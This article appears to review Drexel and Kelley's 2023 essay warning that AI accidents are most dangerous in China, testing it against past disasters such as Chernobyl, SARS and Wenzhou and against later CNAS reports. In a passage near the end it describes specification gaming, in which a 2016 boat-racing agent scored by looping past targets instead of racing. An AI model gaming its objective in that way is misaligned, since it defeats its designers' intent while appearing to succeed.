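# "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe": Drexel and Kelley's 2023 warning and what followed

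## What the 2023 essay argued

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley published the essay "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe" in *Foreign Affairs* on May 30, 2023. They argue that accidents with artificial intelligence (AI) could happen anywhere, but that the danger is greatest in China. They write that Chinese companies and officials take technological risk too lightly and are in a hurry to overtake the United States, and that the government has a long habit of mishandling disasters and then hiding them.

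At the time, Drexel was an associate fellow and Kelley a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Drexel had earlier studied Chinese state surveillance and written an opinion piece for Defense One with Klon Kitchen, "Pull US AI Research Out of China". He is now a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute.

The essay came out six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On the day it was published, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their statement concerns existential risk, meaning human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization. Drexel and Kelley set that question aside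 and write about catastrophe, which they do not define. A workable definition is an event that at first overwhelms even a state's highest level of response and kills many people or destroys great wealth, but does not end civilization.

Drexel and Kelley compare the risk of an AI accident to Chernobyl. While the world worried about nuclear war, the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War happened at a civilian power station. They fear that governments will likewise focus on the AI arms race and overlook the danger of an engineer's mistake.

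### What they mean by an AI accident

An AI accident is serious unintended harm from building or using an AI system, as distinct from deliberate misuse. Drexel and Kelley illustrate the danger with three past events, only the first of which was plainly an accident.

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within one afternoon, in the "flash crash". Traders were already nervous and buyers were scarce when one firm's trading program sold 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by a commissioner of the US futures regulator (Chilton, 2010). *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (Rooney, 2010) reports the regulators' finding that the program placed even more sell orders as trading volume rose, and that the selling spread from futures to the underlying shares. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion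 in market value briefly vanished. Nobody intended the crash, but the program was far simpler than a modern AI model, and the accident was American. The following month, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved rules that halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price swings by 10 percent. This supports Drexel and Kelley's claim, elsewhere in the essay, that accidents in the United States tend to produce new safeguards.

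The second event was a demonstration of how AI could be misused. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company, had been invited to tell a conference on chemical and biological weapons how drug-discovery software might be turned to harm. Its scientists took a program that normally avoids toxic compounds and set it to look for them. Scientific American reported in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the program generated 40,000 candidate molecules in less than six hours. The scientists stopped there and tested none of them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, doubted that the exercise proved much, because past weapons programs had repeatedly failed at things that looked possible on paper.

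The third case, the NotPetya malware, was a deliberate attack. The White House blamed the Russian military for releasing it in June 2017 as part of its campaign against Ukraine, and put the damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas in the billions of dollars. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), although the security firm ESET estimated that 80 percent of the harm fell on Ukraine. NotPetya did not involve AI, but Drexel and Kelley worry that an AI-powered attack could run out of control in the same way and harm unintended victims.

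Drexel sorted these dangers more carefully a few weeks later in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, which Joe Webster published in his newsletter, the China-Russia Report, on August 9, 2023. Drexel described new capabilities, such as help with bioweapons or hacking; technical failures, such as a weapon that misidentifies a school as a bunker; and complex systems that depend too heavily on AI. The last two are accidents in the strict sense, while new capabilities do most of their harm when somebody uses them on purpose.

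None of the three events happened in China, and only the drug software was AI of the kind used today. They show what sort of harm is possible but give no reason to expect it from one country more than another. Drexel and Kelley draw on Chinese politics to argue that it is more likely to come from China.

### The chain of argument

Put in the order of cause and effect, which is not quite the order in which Drexel and Kelley present it, the argument runs like this:

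1. The Chinese state suppresses news of disasters, so the public and industry learn little from them.
2. People who seldom hear of technology going wrong are optimistic about it, and companies and officials share the optimism.
3. The state has committed itself to leading the world in AI by 2030.
4. In a race between major powers, the challenger usually accepts more risk than the leader.
5. When something does go wrong, officials hide the bad news, and an accident that they could have contained grows into a catastrophe.
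6. The damage spreads beyond China's borders.

Drexel and Kelley call China's failure to learn from disasters "disaster amnesia". In the United States, they write, an accident fills the news, the public becomes angry and legislators respond. Their example is the February 2023 train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, which released a plume of toxic chemicals. State legislators then took up new safety rules. In China, they argue, censorship suppresses the news coverage, so business owners face little accountability and go on cutting corners. Even scandals that did become public, such as the poisoned infant formula of 2008, ended in scapegoating and limited reform by their account, and the press has less freedom under Xi Jinping than it had then.

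In a 2022 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, against 35 percent of Americans. Drexel and Kelley attribute the gap to censorship, but they also mention another explanation. China climbed out of poverty during decades of rapid technological change, so its people have had good reason to associate new technology with a better life. A survey can't show which explanation is right. Kelley was more careful in the Webster interview, where she said that optimism alone does not necessarily make China more dangerous and that people should worry about its causes. The essay's account of officials' attitudes relies partly on Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology executive and AI expert, who has praised his government's willingness to accept risks that would frighten American politicians.

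Theorists have long feared that competition over AI would push every competitor to neglect safety. Drexel and Kelley argue that the pressure is unequal and that the country behind gives way to it more readily. This is plausible, but the cases they cite, including Mao's Great Leap Forward and the satellite launches of the 1990s, are examples of Chinese haste and don't show whether challengers take more risks than leaders. Drexel and Kelley also describe China as strong in AI, crediting it with nearly 30 percent of citations in AI journals in 2021, twice the American share, and about 45 percent more top-tier AI engineers than the United States. These figures are consistent with catch-up risk-taking only if China is close enough behind to build dangerous systems but still feels pressure to catch up.

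Drexel and Kelley argue that accidents in China can escalate into catastrophes because officials who report trouble to their superiors put their own positions at risk. Officials therefore suppress the reports, and early signs never reach anyone who could act on them while the problem might still be easy to fix. Drexel and Kelley see this pattern in the SARS outbreak of 2002 and again in COVID-19. They acknowledge that China's AI drive had not yet produced a crisis, so their argument is a forecast by analogy.

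Drexel and Kelley say least about how the damage would reach other countries. Early on they mention new pathogens and the hacking of power grids and oil pipelines. A virus or malware would spread across borders, but the effects of a failure inside a Chinese hospital or ministry might not.

### More accidents, or worse ones?

The essay's central sentence, "The danger of AI accidents is most severe in China," can mean that accidents are more likely in China than elsewhere, or that a given accident would do more harm there because the response would be worse. Drexel and Kelley believe both and move between them without clearly signaling the shift.

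The distinction matters because expected harm is the number of accidents multiplied by the average harm per accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States had twice as many serious AI accidents as China because it built more advanced systems and used them more widely. China would still be the greater danger if its accidents were three times as harmful on average. So a reader can reject the claim about likelihood and still accept the warning.

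Drexel and Kelley give disaster amnesia, optimism and the hurry to catch up as reasons to expect more accidents in China, and officials' suppression of bad news as a reason to expect worse ones. The obvious way to test whether accidents are more likely there is to count them in both countries. But if Drexel and Kelley are right about censorship, the Chinese count will be too low, and a short list of known accidents could mean either that China is careful or that it conceals accidents well. This makes their claim about likelihood hard to refute or confirm. An accident's escalation can be observed only after the accident becomes known.

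Drexel and Kelley also concede that disasters could strike anywhere and that the United States "in particular confronts a high risk of costly failures" because it is pioneering new capabilities. They urge American companies and the government to strengthen their own safety work. This concession is hard to reconcile with a confident claim that accidents are more likely in China, but it does not weaken the claim about escalation. Drexel and Kelley rely on that second claim in their conclusion, where they say that authoritarian states are far more prone to missteps that make an initial mistake worse.

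### Two objections and the replies

Drexel and Kelley expect skeptics to point out that China regulates AI more readily than the United States does. They answer that much of Chinese AI law, like China's internet rules, exists to keep companies obedient to the government and competitive with Western rivals, and to suppress information that threatens the regime.

That may well be right about the motive, but a rule made for political reasons can still slow a company down. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) made this case in the same journal that June, in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. They wrote that Chinese developers already faced a far more stringent environment than American ones. Rules in force since January obliged providers to "dispel rumors" spread with their products, and a draft from April would have made developers verify the truth of their training data. One Chinese chief executive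 joked to Xiao that his country's language models weren't even allowed to count to 10, because eight and nine recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. These controls delay products and make companies cautious about what a chatbot says, but they don't test whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. Drexel and Kelley's reply therefore still holds in a narrower form, because most of the rules, though strict, didn't address dangers of that kind.

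The other objection is that China lags behind the United States, and that the most advanced systems are the riskiest. Drexel and Kelley grant the American lead but reply that an advanced model is easy to steal, copy or clone and then alter, perhaps by removing its safety features. They also argue that tinkering with other people's systems can bring out dangerous abilities their makers did not foresee, and mention that models have been combined to plan and carry out chemical experiments. They add that the greatest strength of China's technology sector is adapting foreign inventions quickly.

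Toner, Xiao and Ding start from much the same fact and draw a different lesson. The Chinese researchers they spoke to put their country's language models at least two or three years behind the best American ones, and Toner, Xiao and Ding thought that relying on reworked foreign research would make it hard for China to lead. They concluded that the United States could regulate AI without handing the race to Beijing, as some feared. The estimated lag weakens the case for an early Chinese catastrophe from a home-grown frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. It does little to answer the worry about copying, but that worry is not specific to China. A stolen or copied model is dangerous in anyone's hands, and some of the responsibility lies with the laboratory that failed to protect it.

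### What they proposed

The essay ends by recommending measures for the United States. Industry and government should further restrict the commercial flow of easily weaponized AI research to China, including through joint ventures and Chinese investments. American diplomats should promote global AI safety standards. The United States, together with other countries, should monitor advanced AI laboratories around the world for safety problems and plan for failures whose effects spread. Drexel and Kelley note that the United States has monitored Chinese biological laboratories, nuclear reactors and space operations in this way before.

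Monitoring follows most directly from the essay's argument, because if Chinese officials will hide an accident, other countries need their own way to learn about it. Restricting research is harder to reconcile with the rest of the essay, since a country that takes risks because it feels behind may take more risks when its rival tries to keep it behind. Drexel and Kelley do not discuss this problem. They could reply that the benefit of reducing access to dangerous research outweighs the added pressure, but they would need to argue for that.

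Other writers at the time saw the same danger but proposed different responses. CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022), a commentary first published in Foreign Policy, treats AI accidents, above all military ones, as a shared threat that the two countries should reduce together. A week after Drexel and Kelley's essay, Wright (2023), in *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, called a cold war between the two AI superpowers "a recipe for apocalypse", a view that treats the rivalry itself as the hazard, whichever country has the accident.

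### First reception

On June 1, 2023, Good (2023), the editor of CNN's Global Briefing newsletter, summarized the essay directly after the extinction statement. His version was milder than the original. He wrote that if humanity is to suffer an AI disaster, it "might well come from China".

In the August interview, Webster asked whether anyone in China was warning about AI. Kelley answered that relatively few people were, and that it was unclear how much influence they had. She recalled that people who raised the alarm in earlier health crises had been harassed and detained, and she wondered whether Beijing's support for international standards was for show. Drexel cited a survey of Chinese writing on AI safety from before ChatGPT, compiled by Jeffrey Ding, one of the June essay's three authors, and said the writers seemed "somewhat peripheral". He added that a handful of Chinese nationals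 had signed recent open statements on AI risk, but he could not tell how much that meant.

Drexel was blunter about policy than he had been in Foreign Affairs. He said Americans should not expect China to abide by international norms without solid verification, which might come too late. He therefore favored monitoring Chinese laboratories and limiting China's access to the most dangerous capabilities, and he called the American restrictions on chip exports a step in that direction. The essay had not mentioned chips among its remedies. Kelley put more faith in norms, which at least give other countries a concrete standard for judging behavior.

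Published criticism of the essay is scarce. The closest thing to a rebuttal came a year later from Kwan Yee Ng, program manager at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. On Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), she complained of "influential voices" in 2023 who had claimed that China did not care about AI risk or was unlikely to act on it. She named nobody in her opening remarks, and the description fits Drexel and Kelley only loosely.

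Concordia Consulting (2023), in *State of AI Safety in China*, found that Chinese experts commonly discussed the risks of frontier models that year, including in dedicated sessions at leading conferences. This suggests that the concern was not limited to a few marginal voices, and Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that it had risen among Beijing's priorities. But Concordia's findings on practice were closer to what Drexel and Kelley had described. China had strong regulatory tools but was not yet using them against frontier risks. Its laboratories had been largely passive, and the safety tests they made public dealt mainly with truthfulness and toxic content, and much less with dangerous capabilities.

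## Whether past disasters support the claim

Drexel and Kelley had no Chinese AI disaster to cite, so *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* relies on about a dozen disasters of other kinds, most of them Chinese. The Great Leap Forward, a rocket crash and the first gene-edited babies are mainly about haste. Chernobyl, SARS, COVID-19 and an HIV epidemic are about officials who hid bad news while the harm grew. The poisoned infant formula of 2008 and the Wenzhou train collision of 2011 are supposed to show that China fails to learn.

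### Haste

The Great Leap Forward is the largest case and the least like an AI accident. Mao wanted to overtake Britain in steel within 15 years, and the famine that followed killed about 30 million people by Drexel and Kelley's figure, though scholars' estimates range from roughly 15 million to 45 million. The cause was a policy that a dictator forced on the whole country, not an engineer's mistake. It is better evidence about concealment, since local officials reported harvests that did not exist and the state took grain based on those reports.

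The rocket crash is more relevant. On February 15, 1996, a new Chinese rocket, the Long March 3B, carrying an American-built satellite, veered off course seconds after its first liftoff and hit a hillside near the launch site. Drexel and Kelley say the number of victims is unknown. China's official count is six dead, but foreign witnesses suspected many more. Drexel and Kelley omit the aftermath. Insurers demanded an outside review, and American satellite makers took part in it. After one more failure that August, the Long March rockets flew for about 13 years without another. The US government later penalized the American companies for sharing know-how, which it regarded as a security breach. The case does show haste, but it also shows that China corrected a fault with foreign help.

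He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in November 2018. His case is weak evidence about China's attitude to risk because he was one ambitious scientist working largely in secret. Drexel and Kelley write that he at first received high praise in China, and some state media did praise him. But more than 100 Chinese scientists condemned him almost at once, a court sent him to prison for three years, and a 2021 amendment to the criminal law made implanting edited embryos a crime.

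Chernobyl is the essay's best example of catch-up risk-taking, though Drexel and Kelley use it for something else. The journalist Adam Higginbotham drew on Soviet archives for his history of Chernobyl. In *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4*, he recounts that the plant came out of a crash reactor-building program, which the Soviet government approved in 1966 to catch up with nuclear power in the West. But those in the lead also hurry. Three months before Chernobyl exploded, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after managers at a contractor overruled their own engineers, and seven astronauts died.

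### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded at about 1:25 a.m. on April 26, 1986. Later that morning the plant's director signed a report that greatly understated the radiation around the station. The first official report to reach the Politburo, included in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), said that the fire was out, the core was being cooled and the nearby city of Pripyat did not need to be evacuated. A Soviet journalist who investigated afterward told the Central Committee that the radiation in the city had been evident within an hour, but that local authorities could do nothing without orders from Moscow. Buses began evacuating people about 36 hours after the explosion. The first sign of the accident abroad was contamination that scientists measured in Sweden, according to the National Security Archive.

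The concealment went on for years. In May the Soviet health ministry raised the permissible radiation dose tenfold. It also told Ukrainian doctors to leave radiation out of the diagnosis for exposed patients who did not have acute radiation sickness, as Higginbotham describes. In July the KGB put the true causes of the accident at the top of a list of secrets.

The most harmful secrecy may have come before the Chernobyl explosion. In 1975 a reactor of the same family near Leningrad partly melted down, and the authorities kept the details from operators at other plants, including Chernobyl. The Wilson Center's *Chernobyl* collection contains a 1979 report in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, warned that flaws in Chernobyl's construction could lead to accidents. The Soviet system could produce warnings, but it was much worse at passing them to the people who needed them or acting on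 them. This is close to what Drexel and Kelley mean by disaster amnesia.

The clearest harm from silence after the explosion was thyroid cancer in people who had drunk milk contaminated with radioactive iodine as children. UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl* put the number of diagnosed cases at about 5,000 by 2006. A prompt warning about milk would have prevented many of them. After a fire at Britain's Windscale reactor in 1957, officials stopped the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland within days, although Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suppressed the full accident report.

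Chernobyl's death toll is disputed, as Drexel and Kelley acknowledge by giving a range from hundreds to tens of thousands. WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005) reported fewer than 50 deaths directly attributed to radiation by then and up to 4,000 eventually. A study described by UN News a year later counted a wider population and allowed for up to 9,000 additional cancer deaths. The Soviet state lost the first day and a half, but then moved people and equipment on an enormous scale. The Chernobyl Forum (2005), a group of UN agencies and the three most affected governments, concluded that evacuation and other official measures substantially reduced people's exposure.

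### SARS and COVID-19

The two epidemics are better evidence, because they happened in China and the harm caused by delay is easier to see. The first known SARS patient fell ill in Guangdong province in November 2002. On February 11, 2003, provincial officials publicly reported 305 cases and played down the danger. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, where other guests caught the virus and carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Officials in Beijing kept understating the outbreak until April, when Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told foreign reporters that the capital's hospitals held many more patients than the health ministry admitted. On April 20 the government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the city's official count rose from 37 cases to 339.

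Drexel and Kelley write that the SARS cover-up lasted about four months "even as" the virus infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774. The totals match the WHO's, but they cover the whole epidemic up to July 2003, and most of the infections became known after the first four months. China brought the disease under control within weeks of admitting to it, using mass quarantine and new hospitals. SARS therefore supports the claim about escalation quite well. China's response also suggests that an authoritarian state can act powerfully once its leaders stop hiding the problem.

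Wuhan's health commission announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on December 31, 2019, and said it had found no clear evidence that the disease spread between people. Police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang three days later for warning his colleagues. The government confirmed human-to-human transmission on January 20 and locked down the city on January 23. In a model that Shengjie Lai and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2020, taking the same measures one week earlier would have cut the number of cases in China by 66 percent, and three weeks earlier by 95 percent. Part of the delay came from concealment, and part from the time any government would have needed to understand a new virus. The Chinese government had spent heavily after SARS to prevent such a delay.

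Beijing is harder to blame for what happened in other countries. By late January every government knew that the virus was contagious. Taiwan and South Korea acted quickly, while the United States and Britain lost weeks through their own delays. Drexel and Kelley say the virus "may well" have come from a high-tech accident, but its origin remains unresolved, so COVID-19 can count here only as a case of concealment.

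Several of the essay's other figures are high estimates that aren't settled. Drexel and Kelley say that seven million people had left Wuhan by January 20, but the city's mayor said five million left before the lockdown. Their figure of at least one million people infected with HIV through the blood trade of the 1990s is an activists' estimate. China's health ministry, working with the WHO and the UN's AIDS program, estimated in 2005 that 69,000 people infected through blood were living with the virus, which leaves out those who had already died. The figure of nearly 200,000 deaths from Chinese nuclear tests appears to come from the Japanese physicist Jun Takada, who calculated it from a model of fallout, not from medical records. The cover-ups were real, and secrecy is one reason the numbers are so uncertain.

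### Does China fail to learn?

On July 23, 2011, lightning damaged signaling equipment on a high-speed line near Wenzhou. A train stopped, the faulty signals showed the line behind it as clear, and a second train ran into it. Forty people died. Workers broke up and buried part of the wreckage within a day or so, which many Chinese people saw as a cover-up. Angry posts spread on social media, and some newspapers ignored orders to drop the story.

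Workers dug up the buried car within days and took it to a nearby station, so Drexel and Kelley are wrong to call the wreckage "now-underground". That December the government published an investigation that blamed a design flaw in the signals and careless approval of the equipment, and named 54 officials for punishment. The government also slowed the trains, suspended approval of new lines while inspectors checked existing ones, and abolished the railway ministry in 2013. The high-speed network has since grown several times over without another crash on that scale, and one would be very hard to hide. Drexel and Kelley's judgment that the reforms had "limited impacts on public safety" looks wrong for high-speed rail.

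Past disasters give more support to Drexel and Kelley's explanation of why countries learn. China changed its railways after the public found out what had happened at Wenzhou and was furious about it. In the formula scandal, the public found out late. The dairy company Sanlu told local officials about contaminated milk powder at the start of August 2008, days before the Beijing Olympics, but the public recall came only in September, after Sanlu's New Zealand partner had alerted its own government. Six babies died and about 300,000 fell ill. If the press is less free under Xi Jinping, as Drexel and Kelley say, the next disaster like Wenzhou may lead to less reform.

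Coal mining is a more complicated case, because the pressure to improve safety came mostly from the central government. According to official figures, deaths in Chinese coal mines fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to fewer than 400 a year by the late 2010s. The government closed thousands of small, dangerous mines and made officials answer for accidents. Since 2004 it has also given each province "death ceilings", yearly limits on various kinds of accidental deaths. Officials who exceed them hurt their chances of promotion.

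The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang examined these ceilings in a 2017 article in the *American Economic Journal*. They found that the number of provinces dropped sharply just above the ceiling. Honest reporting would put about as many provinces just above it as just below, so the drop suggests that officials were adjusting the figures. Reported deaths also fell further in provinces that passed the incentive down to city officials, though some of that extra decline may be manipulation as well. But it is hard to believe that manipulation explains the whole fall in coal mining deaths, because officials would have had to hide more than nine deaths in ten. China can make a dangerous industry much safer without a free press, even while its officials understate the deaths.

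### Disasters in democracies

The larger weakness of the essay's list is that Drexel and Kelley picked disasters that went badly under authoritarian governments. Such a list can show how secrecy makes an accident worse, but not that such accidents are more common or more deadly there than elsewhere. Showing that would also require looking at disasters in democracies and at accidents that authoritarian states contained, which seldom become famous.

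India was a democracy with a free press when a pesticide plant in Bhopal leaked poisonous gas in December 1984. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher. A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had been warning in print since 1982 that the plant could destroy the city, but nobody acted.

Companies and governments in democracies have also hidden information about disasters. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers, BP greatly understated how much oil was escaping, and it later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress. In Japan, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant avoided the word "meltdown" for two months in 2011. The Japanese government held back forecasts of where the radiation would go, and some residents of the town of Namie fled into its path.

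These cases weaken any claim that concealment is unique to authoritarian states. They differ from Chernobyl mainly in how long the concealment lasted. Independent scientists used video of the leaking well to challenge BP's figure within weeks, and the year after the Fukushima accident, an inquiry set up by Japan's parliament called it a man-made disaster. The Chernobyl Forum found that reliable information remained inadequate in the Soviet Union for about two years.

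Cross-country studies avoid the problem of hand-picked cases. In a 2005 article, the economist Matthew Kahn compared deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had no fewer disasters than poor ones, but fewer people died in them. Deaths were also lower in more democratic countries and those with better institutions. Amartya Sen had argued earlier that elections and a free press prevent famines, because a government that must face voters and newspapers cannot ignore starvation. He often contrasted China's famine with independent India, which has had nothing like it. Sen and Jean Drèze also pointed out that ordinary poverty and poor health care in India killed more people every eight years than China's famine had. Democracy seems to protect people better from sudden, visible disasters than from slow ones.

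Ahlbom and Povitkina (2016), in *Gimme Shelter*, combined international data on disasters, democracy and the quality of government, and found that the effect of democracy depends on how well the state carries out its decisions. More democracy went with fewer people affected by natural disasters only where institutions were good. Where they were poor, more people seemed to suffer in democracies than under authoritarian governments. Cevik and Jalles (2023), of the International Monetary Fund, likewise linked corruption to higher death rates from natural disasters, especially in developing countries. The United States counts as a democracy with good institutions in Ahlbom and Povitkina's data, so the comparison with China supports Drexel and Kelley's claim, but the general rule that authoritarian states do worse does not hold.

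All of this research is about earthquakes, floods and storms. Governments do not cause earthquakes, so the studies provide little evidence about whether a country has more accidents. They do provide evidence about how much harm follows when something goes wrong, although much of that harm depends on sound buildings and early warnings rather than secrecy. Authoritarian governments may also undercount their dead, which would make the real gap larger than the measured one.

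### Optimism about AI

Drexel and Kelley's remaining evidence that accidents are more likely in China is the Chinese public's optimism about AI. The gap they cited from the 2022 Ipsos survey has not closed. Malay Mail (2026) reported that in the 2026 edition, 85 percent of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38 percent of Americans and an average of 55 percent across all surveyed countries.

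Censorship probably doesn't explain much of China's optimism about AI. In Malaysia, optimism was at 70 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that between 2022 and 2025 optimism rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, slightly more than the 9 points in China. The Germans and the French have a free press and hear plenty about AI going wrong. Ipsos also surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole.

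Even a perfect survey of the public would reveal little about engineers. Most airline passengers are happy to fly, yet aviation is one of the most safety-conscious industries. Drexel and Kelley cite surveys suggesting that engineers in American AI laboratories are more safety-conscious than the American public. The two groups may differ in China too. A better measure would be what laboratories do before they release a model.

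### What the record implies for AI

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much each part of the argument matters. It estimates the expected number of catastrophes by multiplying the number of risky AI deployments by the chance that each causes an accident and the chance that the accident escalates.

| Invented case | Risky deployments | Accident rate | Chance of escalation | Expected catastrophes |
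|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 1% | 10% | 0.010 |
| China | 4 | 2% | 20% | 0.016 |
| China, fewer deployments | 2 | 2% | 20% | 0.008 |
| China, American accident rate | 4 | 1% | 20% | 0.008 |

In this example, each Chinese deployment is four times as dangerous as an American one, so the United States is the greater source of danger if it has more than four times as many risky deployments as China. That is the case when China has two, but when China has four, China is the greater source.

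The last row matters most for Drexel and Kelley. Of the steps in their argument, the historical record best supports a higher chance of escalation in China, with SARS and the first weeks of COVID-19 as the strongest cases. The evidence for a higher accident rate is much weaker, and coal mines and high-speed trains count against it. If escalation is the only difference, China is less dangerous than the United States on these numbers. The essay's conclusion would require either an even larger gap in escalation or evidence from AI itself about how often each country's systems fail.

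How well these disasters apply to AI also depends on how fast an AI accident unfolds. At Chernobyl and in both epidemics, there were days or weeks when a warning would have kept children from drinking the milk or travelers from boarding trains. An AI accident as fast as the 2010 flash crash would be over before any official could suppress a report of it. Concealment would do far more damage if a fault spread slowly, for example if a medical system gave subtly wrong advice in hundreds of hospitals and each hospital concealed its errors.

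## How Drexel's position changed from 2024 to 2026

After the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Drexel wrote several reports on AI at CNAS and then an essay at the Hudson Institute. He kept his low opinion of how the Chinese government handles dangerous technology, but his advice to the United States changed. AI accidents were the main subject in 2023, one of four topics in the 2025 report, and absent from the June 2026 essay.

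### Defining catastrophe

Drexel and Kelley had left "catastrophe" undefined. Drexel supplied a definition in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which he wrote with Caleb Withers, a research associate there. They rank crises by how well a state can cope with them:

| Crisis | Response |
|---|---|
| Emergency | Local authorities deal with it. |
| Disaster | Regional authorities deal with it. |
| Catastrophe | The highest levels of the state respond, but at first they cannot manage it or they mismanage it, and the losses of life or wealth are large. |
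| Existential | No state can cope, and civilization collapses for good or humanity dies out. |

Drexel and Withers wanted to separate AI catastrophes from the bitter argument about human extinction. They write that many catastrophic AI risks are variants of dangers the US government already takes seriously, such as nuclear escalation, biological attacks and financial meltdowns. The CNAS press release (2024) also called catastrophic AI risks more likely than existential ones.

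By this definition, the same event can be a disaster in a country that handles it well and a catastrophe in one that handles it badly. A government that hides bad news will therefore have more catastrophes than another with the same number of accidents. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it builds escalation into the definition, which makes the conclusion about China easier to reach.

The report sorts the causes of AI catastrophes into four "dimensions" of AI safety: new capabilities, technical failures, the integration of AI into complex systems, and the conditions in which companies develop AI.

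New capabilities include latent ones, which a model has but nobody has noticed. A company could release a model without knowing that it can help someone design a pathogen.

One of the technical failures is specification gaming, in which a system does what its goal literally requires but not what its designers intended. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game. The program circled a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly because this scored more than finishing the race.

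Integrating AI into complex systems brings automation bias, people's habit of trusting a machine over their own judgment. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examine it in Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and air defense, and warn that it can lead knowledgeable people to make obvious errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British plane and an American one that the system had misidentified as missiles, killing three crew members.

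The conditions of development include an industry's safety culture, meaning its shared habits of noticing, reporting and correcting hazards. In a poor safety culture, an engineer who finds a fault might keep quiet because the launch is next week.

Drexel and Withers expect catastrophes to come mostly from combinations of these problems. For example, a company in a hurry might skip a test and sell a power grid's operators a control program that meets its stated goal in unintended ways. The operators might then trust the program for too long.

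All of that could happen in any country, but Drexel and Withers think people underappreciate the "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China", which they attribute to the conditions in which AI is developed there. Their reasons are the ones from 2023 (haste, mismanaged crises and censorship), supported by much of the same history and the same Ipsos survey. They are more exact about catch-up risk-taking, though, writing that the countries that accept the greatest risks are those that see themselves as *slightly* behind.

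Their conclusion is also clearer than the 2023 essay, which alternated between the claims that China would have more accidents and that it would have worse ones. A claim about catastrophes covers both, but it still needs evidence for each, and the evidence that China has more accidents had not improved.

In mid-2024, Drexel and Withers conceded that there were signs of a "budding" awareness of AI safety in China. Two months later, Sheehan described the concern as rising quickly in Beijing. Drexel and Withers also conceded that existing AI did not yet significantly change the risk of catastrophe in any one field, at least not obviously, because its use in the most dangerous fields had barely begun. They wrote this before models became good at hacking, so the warning about China was still a forecast, as it had been a year earlier.

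They also warn that AI can fill a country's news and social media with falsehoods, which makes it harder for the state to cope with a crisis. This danger doesn't fit the emphasis on China, because an open society is probably at least as exposed to it as a censored one.

The report's recommendations include testing models better and planning for AI catastrophes abroad that might reach the United States. Such planning makes sense whether Chinese accidents turn out to be frequent or merely badly handled.

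Officials took an interest in the report, though this does not show that they agreed with it about China. Drexel discussed the subject with staff from the Department of Homeland Security, the State Department and the House Committee on Homeland Security at a July panel, CNAS's *AI Catastrophic Risks and National Security* (2024). The Homeland Security Digital Library also featured the report in *AI and Catastrophic Risks for National Security*. In August, CNAS (2024) published another report, in which Drexel and Withers applied the argument to biotechnology. They warned that competition could put speed ahead of safety, and that the risk was "particularly acute" in China.

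### Outcompeting China

CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), which Drexel wrote alone, covers four subjects: the norms of war, the power of the state over its citizens, genetic engineering, and catastrophic risk. He rates how likely the United States and China are to cooperate on each. His highest rating is "medium-low", for cooperation on catastrophic risk. He rates cooperation on war and genetic engineering "low", and on state power "negligible".

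Drexel thinks the United States and China can influence catastrophic risk through agreements between governments, international industry forums and the safety cultures of their own AI sectors. He considers China's poor safety culture the greatest danger, despite the government's regulations. A treaty doesn't change how engineers behave, so he concludes that spreading American AI abroad may achieve more than a limited agreement with Beijing.

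He also wants American leaders to speak less about AI risk to foreign audiences. He writes that developing countries have been skeptical of American talk about existential risk, and that some fear strict safety rules would keep them from making full use of AI. China has encouraged that suspicion. In announcing the report, CNAS (2025) said that American caution might push these countries toward China's "disaster-prone approach to AI acceleration". Drexel wants diplomacy on AI safety to continue, but more discreetly.

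Exporting American AI would address only part of the danger Drexel describes. A hospital in Kenya that buys an American system instead of a Chinese one protects its patients from faults in the Chinese system, which helps them if the American system is safer. But the sale wouldn't stop a laboratory in Beijing from losing control of a model, or officials from hiding the accident, which is what Drexel and Kelley feared in 2023.

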